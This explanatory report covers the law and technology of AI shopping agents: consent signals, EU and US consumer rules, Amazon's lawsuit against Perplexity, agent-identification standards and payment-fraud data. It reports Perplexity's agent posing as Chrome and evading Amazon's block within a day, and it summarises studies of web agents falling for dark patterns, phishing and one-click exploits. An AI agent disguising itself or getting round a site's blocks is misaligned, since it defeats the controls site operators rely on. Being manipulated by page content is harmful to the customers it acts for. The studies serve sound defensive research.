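In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a way to answer cookie notices without clicking. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law, would have added an Article 88b to the GDPR. The article would have required websites to let people consent or refuse by "automated and machine-readable means" and to respect their choice. Larger browser makers would have had to build in a way to send that choice, and media services would have been exempt.

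The proposed text did not specify what kind of software had to send the signal, so an agent could plausibly have sent it too. A signal of consent still had to meet the GDPR's conditions, which again makes refusal easier to automate. The existing Global Privacy Control signal, which has legal force in several US jurisdictions, sends a single value and suits a customer who wants to refuse all tracking. Advanced Data Protection Control, another existing signal, lets people opt in to particular purposes and organisations, so it comes closer to specific consent.

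In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the board of national data protection authorities and the data protection supervisor for EU institutions strongly supported tackling consent fatigue, including with such signals. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also supports the signals but wants the law itself, rather than technical standards, to define what a signal means.

The member states removed Article 88b from the Council's draft in June 2026, and 19 organisations, businesses and academics asked in September for it to be restored (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*). The Council's final negotiating position, agreed on 21 October, still leaves it out (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). That position would make sites wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again and would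 exempt six purposes from consent. The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). If Parliament doesn't revive the signal, agents will still have to find the refusal button on every site.

### The order button

Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires a shop to make the consumer aware of certain facts directly before an online order, including the main characteristics of the goods, the total price and, for a subscription, its duration. The order button may carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear equivalent. If the button does not comply, the consumer is not bound by the order. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case about a hotel booking, that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is.

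The directive requires shops to ensure that "the consumer" explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. Read literally, this would let customers back out of any purchase an agent made while they slept, even one they had asked for, and shops would have good reason to refuse agents. Under another reading, a shop meets the requirement by displaying a correct page, and a customer who sends software to read it accepts that arrangement. The second reading is more convincing because a shop controls what it displays but not who reads it.

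The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for European law, has taken a similar approach. Its interim report of December 2023, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, tested the main consumer directives against the use of digital assistants and set out eight principles. They cover how to attribute an assistant's actions and keep the shop's duties to inform in force. Together these suggest that a shop can't drop the label just because software is reading it, and that a customer normally can't escape the contract just because they were asleep when the assistant placed the order.

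The institute adopted a fuller set of rules in April 2025. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* cover four subjects:

- how companies should design assistants
- the terms on which they supply them to consumers
- the contracts that assistants make
- the supplier's liability to third parties

The last could matter to a shop that loses money because of a badly designed assistant. The obligations on businesses vary with their size. None of this binds anyone unless lawmakers adopt it. The European Law Institute's work with UNCITRAL on model contract terms, described in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, runs until March 2027.

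The Portuguese consumer organisation DECO (2025) argues that people often don't realise a chatbot or virtual assistant has made a contract for them, and may never have actively consented to it. It wants specific regulation, including explicit consent mechanisms.

An order placed through a protocol such as AP2 is harder to fit into the directive, because the shop may have no page or button. The customer approves the permission on a screen, and the AI company could put the required wording there. But with an overnight permission, the customer doesn't see the final total. If the wording is missing or unclear, the shop risks losing the contract even though it didn't design the screen.

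### Changing one's mind afterwards

For the shoes, the 14-day right to withdraw largely makes up for the unread page. The period starts when the parcel arrives, so the customer learns of the purchase in time to cancel it. Since June 2026, EU shops have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, which an agent could use as easily as the order button.

The right of withdrawal doesn't cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for a fixed date, goods made to order, or food that spoils quickly. People might well want an agent for these purchases, since good offers disappear quickly. For an online subscription, the 14 days run from the day of the contract, and no parcel arrives to alert the customer. A customer who doesn't check the agent's messages may learn of the purchase from a card statement after the period has ended.

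Buyers of digital content lose the right to withdraw from the purchase if, at checkout, they expressly agree to an immediate download and acknowledge that this ends the right. On many sites, they do both by ticking one box. An agent that ticks it gives up the buyer's right to withdraw, which was supposed to protect buyers when nobody had read the page.

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent to tracking must be as easy as giving it. But when an agent gave the consent, the customer first has to know which sites the agent visited and what it accepted there. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that if a user revokes consent partway through a delegated task, the revocation may not reach every service and agent involved.

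### A discount that starts a subscription

Suppose a US shop sells a pair of shoes for $109, or for $98 to members of a club that is free for 30 days and then costs $15 a month. An agent looking for the lowest price has a reason to join.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 governs offers like this. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before it obtains the customer's billing details, get the customer's "express informed consent" before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's stricter "click-to-cancel" rule on procedural grounds, so the 2010 Act and state laws remain the main rules for these offers.

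State contract law probably attributes the agent's tick to the customer, as the previous section explained, but that does not make the customer informed. A shop that knows it is dealing with software will struggle to argue that the customer understood the $15 charge. A shop that can't tell has a better defence if it disclosed the charge clearly next to an unticked box. Disputes over consent can be expensive for sellers. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

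The customer could avoid the problem with a standing instruction never to start a subscription. As with cookies, a general refusal is easier to give in advance than informed consent to a particular club, because the customer doesn't yet know the club's price.

### Showing that the consumer can open the records

If the shop offers a store credit card, the agent may run into ESIGN's consumer-consent procedure. The procedure applies only where another law requires a business to give consumers information in writing, as credit laws often do, so an ordinary shoe order doesn't trigger it.

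To send such information electronically, the lender must first tell the consumer about any right to paper copies, the right to withdraw consent, and the hardware and software needed. The consumer must then consent electronically in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that they can open the records. For example, a lender might send a test document containing a code and ask the consumer to enter it. An agent could enter the code, but that would show only that the agent can open the file.

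ESIGN counts an individual's legal representative as a consumer, which covers a guardian but not software. One could argue that a customer who handles all their post through an agent does open records that way, but the argument is weaker if the customer stops using the agent and keeps the credit card. Failure to demonstrate that the customer can open the records does not by itself invalidate the credit agreement. However, the lender may have failed to deliver the required disclosures, so it has good reason to have the person complete this step.

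### How agents cope with manipulative pages

Websites often use dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ibrahim and Bianchi, 2025) tested six agents running on three language models. A single dark pattern on a page worked on the agents 41% of the time on average. Changing the pattern's appearance or the underlying code affected how often it worked, so a shop could adjust a page until the pattern worked on agents.

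*SusBench* (2025) tested 29 people and five agents on 313 tasks, using 55 real consumer websites to which it added nine types of dark pattern. Both groups were especially susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted the more obvious types. This is consistent with the cookie test, in which the three models rejected the sensational notice and accepted the ordinary one.

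Better models may not solve the problem. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) reports that larger models were more susceptible to manipulation in *DECEPTICON*, a test that compares manipulative pages with clean versions of them. But in its own tests, which include offers meant to stop a customer from cancelling, larger models were more faithful to the user. The tests differ too much to show which trend would hold in a real shop.

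Some tricks don't require the agent to choose anything. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes shops that slip extra items into the cart when the agent reaches the checkout. An agent can catch this by comparing the cart with its instructions, which software should do better than a tired shopper.

### Whether an agent makes consent weaker or stronger

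*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* supports the view that consent through an agent is weaker. Existing consent mechanisms don't work well for agents, because one instruction can set off many actions at several services with nobody present. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed consent model for agents, supports the opposite view, because an agent can read a policy clause by clause, check it before each action and leave a record that the user or a regulator can inspect.

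The first position compares the agent with a customer who reads the notice, and the second compares it with actual customers, many of whom never read it. *SusBench* provides evidence, though, that agents processing the whole page still fall for the kinds of trick that catch people. Reading the notice also doesn't tell the agent what its user would have wanted. An agent can notice that shop C shares data with 300 advertisers, but it can't tell whether the customer would object unless the customer has expressed a view about that.

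The argument that consent is stronger when given through an agent is therefore good when the agent applies a preference the customer has stated, especially to refuse something, but poor when the agent accepts something new. In that case, the agent's record can show exactly which terms it read and why it clicked, but also that the customer knew nothing about them.

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) proposes a sensible division of labour, in which the agent is a "decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy". The user sets up a privacy profile, reviews high-stakes decisions and can check past ones. The shoe customer's agent could then refuse shop C's cookies and turn down the $15 club without waking the customer, buy the shoes at the ordinary price, and leave the decision about the store card for the customer to make in the morning.

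## Whether a website may shut out a customer's agent, and how it recognises one

A customer can tell an agent which cookies to refuse, but can't make a shop let the agent in. Some shops' terms of use forbid or restrict automated access. To enforce these terms, a shop needs a legal claim against somebody and a way to tell that a visitor is software.

### What the terms forbid

eBay has long banned robots and scrapers. In February 2026 it added AI agents to its user agreement, which now covers "buy-for-me agents" and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". An agent that leaves the final click to the customer is not safe either, because eBay also bars "LLM-driven bots", meaning software that runs on a language model, unless it has given express permission.

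For years, Amazon's Conditions of Use have not permitted "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". Amazon now also has terms for agents, which apply to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent" (quoted in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*). In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to the AI company Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) says these terms require agents to identify themselves.

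Under their written policies, eBay bars agents it has not approved, while Amazon asks agents to identify themselves. If Amazon then blocks the agents that do, the two policies differ little in practice.

### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

The dispute began in November 2024, before Perplexity had a browser. Its "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop and, according to Amazon, to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had a deal.

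In August 2025 Amazon noticed that Perplexity's new browser, Comet, was shopping in customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked Comet's agent. Kaba writes that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity that November. "That Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick makes it no less unlawful," it argued, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

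The outcome depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. If a customer asks it to find running shoes on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then makes the request to Amazon through the customer's logged-in account. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

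Browsers usually identify themselves to websites in a line of text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant there. Amazon said it could have blocked the Assistant if Perplexity had done so.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She considered Amazon likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even though customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

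### Who "accesses" a website

Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed a computer at all.

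Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts from the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that access means entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, so it concerns persons. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges concluded that the customer entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and that Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

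The judges had to deal with an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that favoured Amazon, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. But that decision was mostly about authorisation and assumed access, and Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court had found no access by a browser extension that only collected data already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than collect such data, but its maker's servers likewise had no direct contact with the website.

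Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using the Assistant counted as hacking, customers might be criminals for helping it access their accounts. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this.

The point about tools doesn't clear Perplexity by itself, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, and a company can use a tool to break into a computer. The court decided the appeal based on the route the messages took. If Perplexity's servers sent the clicks to Amazon themselves, customers would hardly notice, but the legal answer might be different.

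The ruling is less convincing on California's anti-hacking law, which also forbids "causing to be accessed". Perplexity's servers direct the browser, so the company arguably causes the access. The judges replied that the law still focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might choose a worse price or product, but the judges considered this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use.

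The court limited its decision. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The ruling concerns the Assistant as described in the evidence at this early stage, and it leaves contract and tort claims open. Cooley reads it as allowing for a different result if an agent has more autonomy, if its maker controls it more closely, or if the maker's servers communicate directly with the website.

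The autonomy reservation is a problem for the shoe customer. Comet's customer gives an instruction, and the Assistant acts on it in the customer's browser. An agent that chooses a shop at three in the morning makes far more of the decision itself. If its maker's servers also contact the shop, it differs from the Assistant in both ways that could matter to a court.

### From hacking law to contract

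On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

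On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), both this complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law, not hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Evidence of direct contact between the two companies' servers would undermine the fact on which the August ruling rests.

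The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that the outcome did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". LinkedIn successfully used its user agreement against hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that the CFAA probably did not forbid the collection, but a lower court then found that hiQ had breached the agreement. hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts.

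But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. IAPP's article points out that Amazon's agent terms are addressed to its users, not to companies such as Perplexity. Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted Amazon's conditions when managing accounts for "Buy with Pro", or that Perplexity wrongfully induces customers to breach their contracts with Amazon. A website's position is weaker when no one logs in. In 2024 a California judge rejected Meta's contract claim against the data company Bright Data because Meta's terms did not cover collecting public data while logged out.

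An older claim, trespass to chattels, protects physical property such as servers from interference. eBay used it in 2000 to stop Bidder's Edge, a price comparison site whose software made up to about 100,000 requests a day. The California Supreme Court narrowed the claim in 2003 by requiring actual or threatened damage to the computer system. One customer's agent does not cause such damage when it shops, but a million agents checking prices every minute might.

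European shops can also rely on contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), which concerned a flight comparison site, the EU's Court of Justice held that a website may use a contract to restrict the use of a database that neither copyright nor database law protects. The website still has to show under national law that the visitor accepted the terms.

### Security, advertising and choice

Amazon's best argument is that it can't protect customers from an agent it can't identify. Kaba's letter cites security research in which a single click let attackers steal data through Comet's assistant, and an audit in which the browser followed a phishing email and asked its user for bank details. If Amazon knew which sessions Comet was running, it could restrict them when a new attack appeared. Kaba also complains that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment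 details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of this danger limited. After the hearing, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether the court would have taken the same view after that hack.

Amazon has objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people’s passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing them. Both statements can be true, since Meta may store a password that the AI model never sees. This protects the password if a malicious page manipulates the model, but not if a thief gets into Meta's storage.

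Perplexity suspects that Amazon has a commercial motive. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* notes that the agent doesn't display the sponsored products that earn Amazon money when people browse. Amazon denies that advertising is its main concern and says it wants to prevent a degraded shopping experience. For example, Amazon wrote in its letter that Comet doesn't offer customers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery.

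Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits Comet less well than it suits an app that advertises the restaurant's menu to the public and takes the orders itself, because Comet's user already has an Amazon account and uses Comet to operate it. In early 2026, small retailers made a similar complaint about Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature, in which an Amazon agent orders from other companies' websites. They said it had listed their products without asking.

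Perplexity's supporters see the Assistant as software that customers choose, as they choose a browser. Perplexity argued on appeal that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their users had installed, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case with Mozilla and others, welcomed the ruling because users operate the tool. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that liability would discourage journalism and research, which also use automated tools (*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). Wu (2026) would go further and presume that an agent acting on a user's directions is authorised.

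Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its demand for a veto. A shop that knows which visitors are agents can slow down a faulty one or ask the customer about a strange order. With that information, The RealReal could have noticed that Muse was renewing its holds on listings for hours. A veto also excludes secure, well-behaved agents, and the security argument does not justify denying customers those.

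### What customers risk

If Perplexity isn't the one using Amazon's website, its customers are. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could then bring anti-hacking or other claims against those customers. He worries that websites could put up so many contractual barriers that people would risk serious accidental liability unless they checked their permission to visit every site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back up Amazon's clear wish to keep agents out. Website operators need the power to keep visitors out so they can stop hostile attacks, and he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

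Prosecution seems unlikely. The Ninth Circuit chose its reading of the CFAA partly to protect users from criminal liability, and according to IAPP's article, *Van Buren* means that breaking contractual conditions on access is not enough for a CFAA claim. A lawsuit over one purchase would cost Amazon far more than it could recover.

The greater risk is that the shop closes the customer's account, which it can do without going to court. A customer who loses an Amazon account over a single purchase may also lose a Prime membership and access to years of purchased films and e-books. The customer may never have seen the clause on agents, particularly if the agent ticked the box that accepted it.

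Goldman also raises *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software for buying scarce tickets. As he understands the murky facts, RMG gave the software to ticket brokers, who ran it with some continuing help from RMG, such as relaying their requests through its own internet addresses. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Courts could reconcile the two cases by looking at how much a software company helps its users, but Goldman warns that the line is undefined and would lead to inconsistent results and expensive defences.

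### The ban on ticket bots

Congress banned one kind of automated buying in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which covers tickets for concerts, sports and other public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Act makes it unlawful to circumvent a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part in the circumvention or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce the Act.

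The Act doesn't forbid software from buying tickets. If a fan's agent waits its turn in the online queue and buys two tickets where the limit is four, the ticket seller has no grounds for complaint under the Act. If the agent opens 50 places in the queue, or uses several accounts to buy ten tickets, it probably breaks the law even though it works for a genuine fan.

A puzzle meant to admit only human visitors is a harder case. A ticket seller may use one to keep its queue fair, and an agent that solves it has arguably circumvented a security measure, even if it then buys only two tickets. The fan could answer that the agent took one place in the queue and stayed within the ticket limit, so it broke neither of the rules that Congress wanted to protect. The Commission has used the Act mainly against brokers. In its first cases, in 2021, it accused three New York businesses of using automated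 software and false accounts to buy tens of thousands of tickets.

EU consumer law similarly bars traders from reselling event tickets to consumers if the traders used software to get around limits on how many tickets a person could buy. Both laws target people who take more than their share, which is narrower than eBay's ban on all unapproved agents.

### Why puzzles no longer keep software out

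The CAPTCHA dates from around 2000, when websites were struggling with programs that opened thousands of email accounts, posted spam or guessed passwords. It stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The designers chose tasks that were easy for people and hard for computers, such as reading distorted letters and, later, picking out the pictures with traffic lights. The test took a person a few seconds but seriously hindered a spammer trying to open 10,000 accounts.

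That worked only while computers were bad at reading distorted text and recognising objects, which are now routine tasks for AI models. Searles and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), had 1,400 people solve about 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with those published for bots. The people got between 50% and 85% right, depending on the type, and the bots between 85% and 100%. A site that makes its puzzles harder may therefore lose human customers first, especially those with poor sight or hearing. Spammers have also long been able to pay people to solve the puzzles for them.

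Many sites now calculate how suspicious a visit seems from the browser, the network address, the visitor's past activity and the way the pointer moves, and show a puzzle only as a last resort. This catches crude software on rented servers, but is much less useful against an agent in the customer's own browser, because its visits look like the customer's.

### Signed requests

Instead of trying to expose software, a website can let well-behaved software identify itself. A user-agent string is not enough, because any program can claim to be Chrome, as Comet did. Web Bot Auth, a standard in development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces that claim with a cryptographic signature. It works like this for an agent that runs on an AI company's servers:

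1. The company creates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website. It may also register with a firm such as Cloudflare, which protects many sites from unwanted traffic.
2. When the agent visits a shop, it adds a signature to its request. The signature covers the shop's web address, the time of signing and an expiry time. The request also shows where to find the public key.
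3. The shop, or the firm that protects it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if the signature has expired or was meant for a different shop.
4. The shop then applies its own rules. It might let the agent browse and buy, limit it to 30 pages a minute, or refuse it.

A program can falsely use a company's name, but it can't produce the company's signature without the secret key. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests this way since 2025.

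The signature shows which company is responsible for the traffic, but not whether the agent is following its instructions or which customer sent it. A shop that has trouble with one user's agent may therefore end up blocking everyone who uses that company's service.

Signing also makes an agent easier to refuse, and Perplexity had a reason not to announce an agent that Amazon intended to block. If shops use signatures mainly to refuse agents, honest agents will be shut out while disguised ones get through. Shops can encourage signing by giving signed agents advantages such as fewer puzzles or reliable access to prices and stock. Small developers worry that if a few large security firms decide whose signatures count, a new agent may need those firms' approval before it can visit much of the web.

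### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it introduced with Cloudflare in October 2025, on the same method of signing requests. It adds information that a shop needs for a sale. For the overnight shoe purchase, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. **Registration.** The company behind the agent joins Visa's programme. Visa vets it and lists its public key in a directory that shops can consult.
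2. **Signature.** The agent signs its request to shop B. The signature covers the shop's address and the particular page, expires within minutes, and includes a number that the agent uses only once. A label shows whether the agent is browsing or wants to pay.
3. **The shop's check.** Shop B, or the firm that protects its site, looks up the key and verifies the signature. It also checks the time and makes sure that it has not seen the number before, so nobody can record a genuine request and send it again.
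4. **Outcome.** If everything matches, shop B lets the agent continue. If not, the shop can treat the visitor like any other unknown software, with a puzzle, a slower connection or a refusal.

The agent can also send signed details about the customer, such as a disguised form of an email address. Shop B can check these against its records to recognise an existing customer without asking for a password. At checkout, the agent can add payment information, which may include a payment token. All these parts carry the same one-time number, so a thief can't attach one customer's details to another customer's request.

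This gives a shop much more information than Web Bot Auth does, but the shop has to trust Visa's judgement about which agents are legitimate, and an agent outside the programme gets no benefit, however careful it is. The signature also proves less than a signed permission, because it shows that a registered agent is trying to buy the shoes but not that the customer asked for them.

### Agents in the customer's own browser

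Neither system works well for an agent like Comet's Assistant. The customer's computer sends the requests, so it would need the secret key to sign them. If the AI company put the same key on millions of computers, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign anything. The company could keep the key on its server and sign each request there, but that would slow down every page and tell the company which pages the customer visits. Customers also switch between browsing themselves and using the agent within a single session. Someone might scroll through ten pairs of shoes, let the agent compare them, and then take over again.

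The Ninth Circuit's decision makes this arrangement more attractive to AI companies. The table compares it with two others under the CFAA.

| How the agent works | Who contacts the shop | Signing requests | The AI company's risk under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the customer's own browser | The customer's computer | Difficult | Low, if it works like Comet |
| On the company's server, in the customer's account | The company | Easy | Open |
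| On the company's server, on public pages only | The company | Easy | Low, under the *hiQ* decision |

When agents shop in a customer's account, the makers of the agents that are hardest to recognise therefore have the best legal defence. A company that moved its agent to its own servers and signed every request would be more open with shops, but might face more legal risk as a result.

In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore advises treating a valid session only as evidence of control over the account. This suits agents that a shop can't detect, because the shop can stop trying to work out whether a person or an agent is acting and concentrate on what the visitor is trying to do. Looking at shoe sizes needs no extra protection, but changing the delivery address and then ordering five laptops deserves a closer look, even if the customer is the one doing it.

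A shop could also build a route for agents, like the specialist routes that solicitors and carers already use. The customer would log in once and give the agent its own access, which might let it view past orders and spend up to €120 but not change the password. The shop would then recognise the agent by its access, wherever it ran, and the customer could cancel that access without changing the password. Building the route takes work, and an agent has little reason to use it if it offers less than the customer's own login. It would be a better fit for shops that want agents' business than for shops that want to keep agents away.

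### Proving that a person is behind a request

A shop may need to know only that each request comes from a different person, not who that person is or which company made the agent. Suppose it releases 500 pairs of a sought-after shoe and allows one pair per person. It needs to distinguish 500 customers from one reseller with 500 agents. A signature from an AI company isn't enough, because the reseller can open many accounts with the same company.

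*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The person might have to show a passport or appear in person to get it, and then keeps the secret part on a phone.

When shop A asks for proof, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one. It also gives the shop a pseudonym, which is always the same for that customer at that shop, so the shop can refuse a second pair. The customer has a different pseudonym at shop B, and the two shops can't link the pseudonyms even if they compare records. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials.

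The proposal explicitly covers AI agents. A customer could let an agent present a personhood credential to show the shop that a person sent the agent. A CAPTCHA, by contrast, is supposed to establish that the visitor is human.

The first worry is privacy. The cryptography protects people when they use the credential, but the issuer still has to check them when they enrol, and some methods are intrusive. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting the data there. Supporters reply that issuers can use existing identity documents instead of new biometric databases, and that people could choose between several issuers. But then one person could hold several credentials, so the shop might have to accept selling each person three or four pairs instead of one.

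Websites might also demand the credential where it isn't needed. If reading the news required proof of personhood, people who now browse without any credential would be worse off, even though the proof would not reveal their names. The law could limit when websites may ask for it. For a shoe order, the privacy gain is small because shop A needs a name and address for the delivery. The credential is more useful for earlier steps, such as joining the queue or comparing prices.

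Others would be left out altogether. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and many more have no suitable phone. Issuers could enrol people in person or let members of their community vouch for them, and websites could offer another way in to anyone without a credential. But if it is easy, the reseller's agents will use it too. Shop A could reserve most of its 500 pairs for customers with credentials and sell the rest in its physical shop, but that would help only people who live nearby.

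A reseller could also pay people to lend their credentials. Each lender could still buy only one pair, so 400 pairs would require finding and paying 400 people, which costs much more than opening 400 accounts. Shop A can't tell a lender's agent from a genuine customer's, because both present a real person's credential. It would need evidence of what that person wanted, which a personhood credential does not provide.

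## How much protection a human approval gives

Asking the customer to approve each purchase would give evidence of what they wanted, provided they understood what they were approving. But no large study has yet tested how often such approvals stop shopping agents from making bad purchases, so the best evidence comes from payment fraud and from software developers who approve an agent's commands.

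### Card fraud with and without the check

The EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) compare fraud in payments made with and without strong customer authentication. Their latest figures, in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), run to the end of 2024. Within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the fraud rate for card payments was twice as high without the check as with it. When the merchant's PSP was outside the area, the rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

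Stolen card details account for 56% of the value of fraud in remote card payments. A thief can type in a stolen number but doesn't have the customer's phone or fingerprint, so the approval check stops the purchase. This protection hardly depends on the customer's attention. If the customer sleeps through the bank's message, the payment fails.

Agents could weaken the protection that human approval gives. Most people today have reason to be suspicious when they are asked to approve a purchase while they aren't shopping. A customer whose agent shops all day will expect such requests and may mistake a thief's request for one from the agent.

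The twofold difference is only a rough measure of what the check achieves. A clean experiment would check a random half of a set of similar payments. Instead, providers skip the check for payments that look safe, so the unchecked group is less risky to begin with, which hides some of the benefit. Criminals also look for shops and payment types where nobody will ask for a fingerprint, so some of the fraud in the unchecked group would move elsewhere if providers checked everything.

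The two groups also contain different mixes of purchases. A contactless tap in a supermarket usually skips the check and a card payment with a PIN passes it, but both are much safer than buying online. In 2024, fraud made up 0.091% of the value of remote card payments and 0.007% of the value of in-person ones.

Bank transfers that passed the check had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, but the EBA and ECB don't conclude that the check causes fraud. The raw comparison is misleading because providers apply the check to larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, which criminals have little chance of exploiting.

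The figures for particular exemptions are more useful for judging agents, because an agent that pays overnight has to rely on an exemption. The figures cover remote card payments in the second half of 2024.

| Why the payment skipped the check | Fraud rate by value |
|---|---|
| Trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Merchant-initiated | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment of the same amount | 0.13% |

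Payments to trusted payees had the lowest fraud rate, but this may be due more to which shops customers list, or to how providers classify payments, than to customers approving shops in advance. The rate was 0.19% two years earlier, and among bank transfers, payments to trusted payees had above-average fraud.

### When the rightful payer approves the fraud

The check works much less well against a criminal who persuades the customer to pay. In 2024 such manipulation accounted for almost €1.9 billion, or 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers, up from 65% the year before. For cards the share was only about 9%, probably because thieves can still use stolen card details in many places without having to talk to anyone.

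A typical victim gets a call from someone who claims to work for their bank and says their savings are in danger. The victim then moves the money to a "safe" account. The bank's app may display the correct amount and payee, and the victim may read both carefully. They approve the payment because they believe the caller's story, and the details in the app are consistent with it. When it announced the figures, the EBA (2025) said the check was still effective against the fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers would need new countermeasures.

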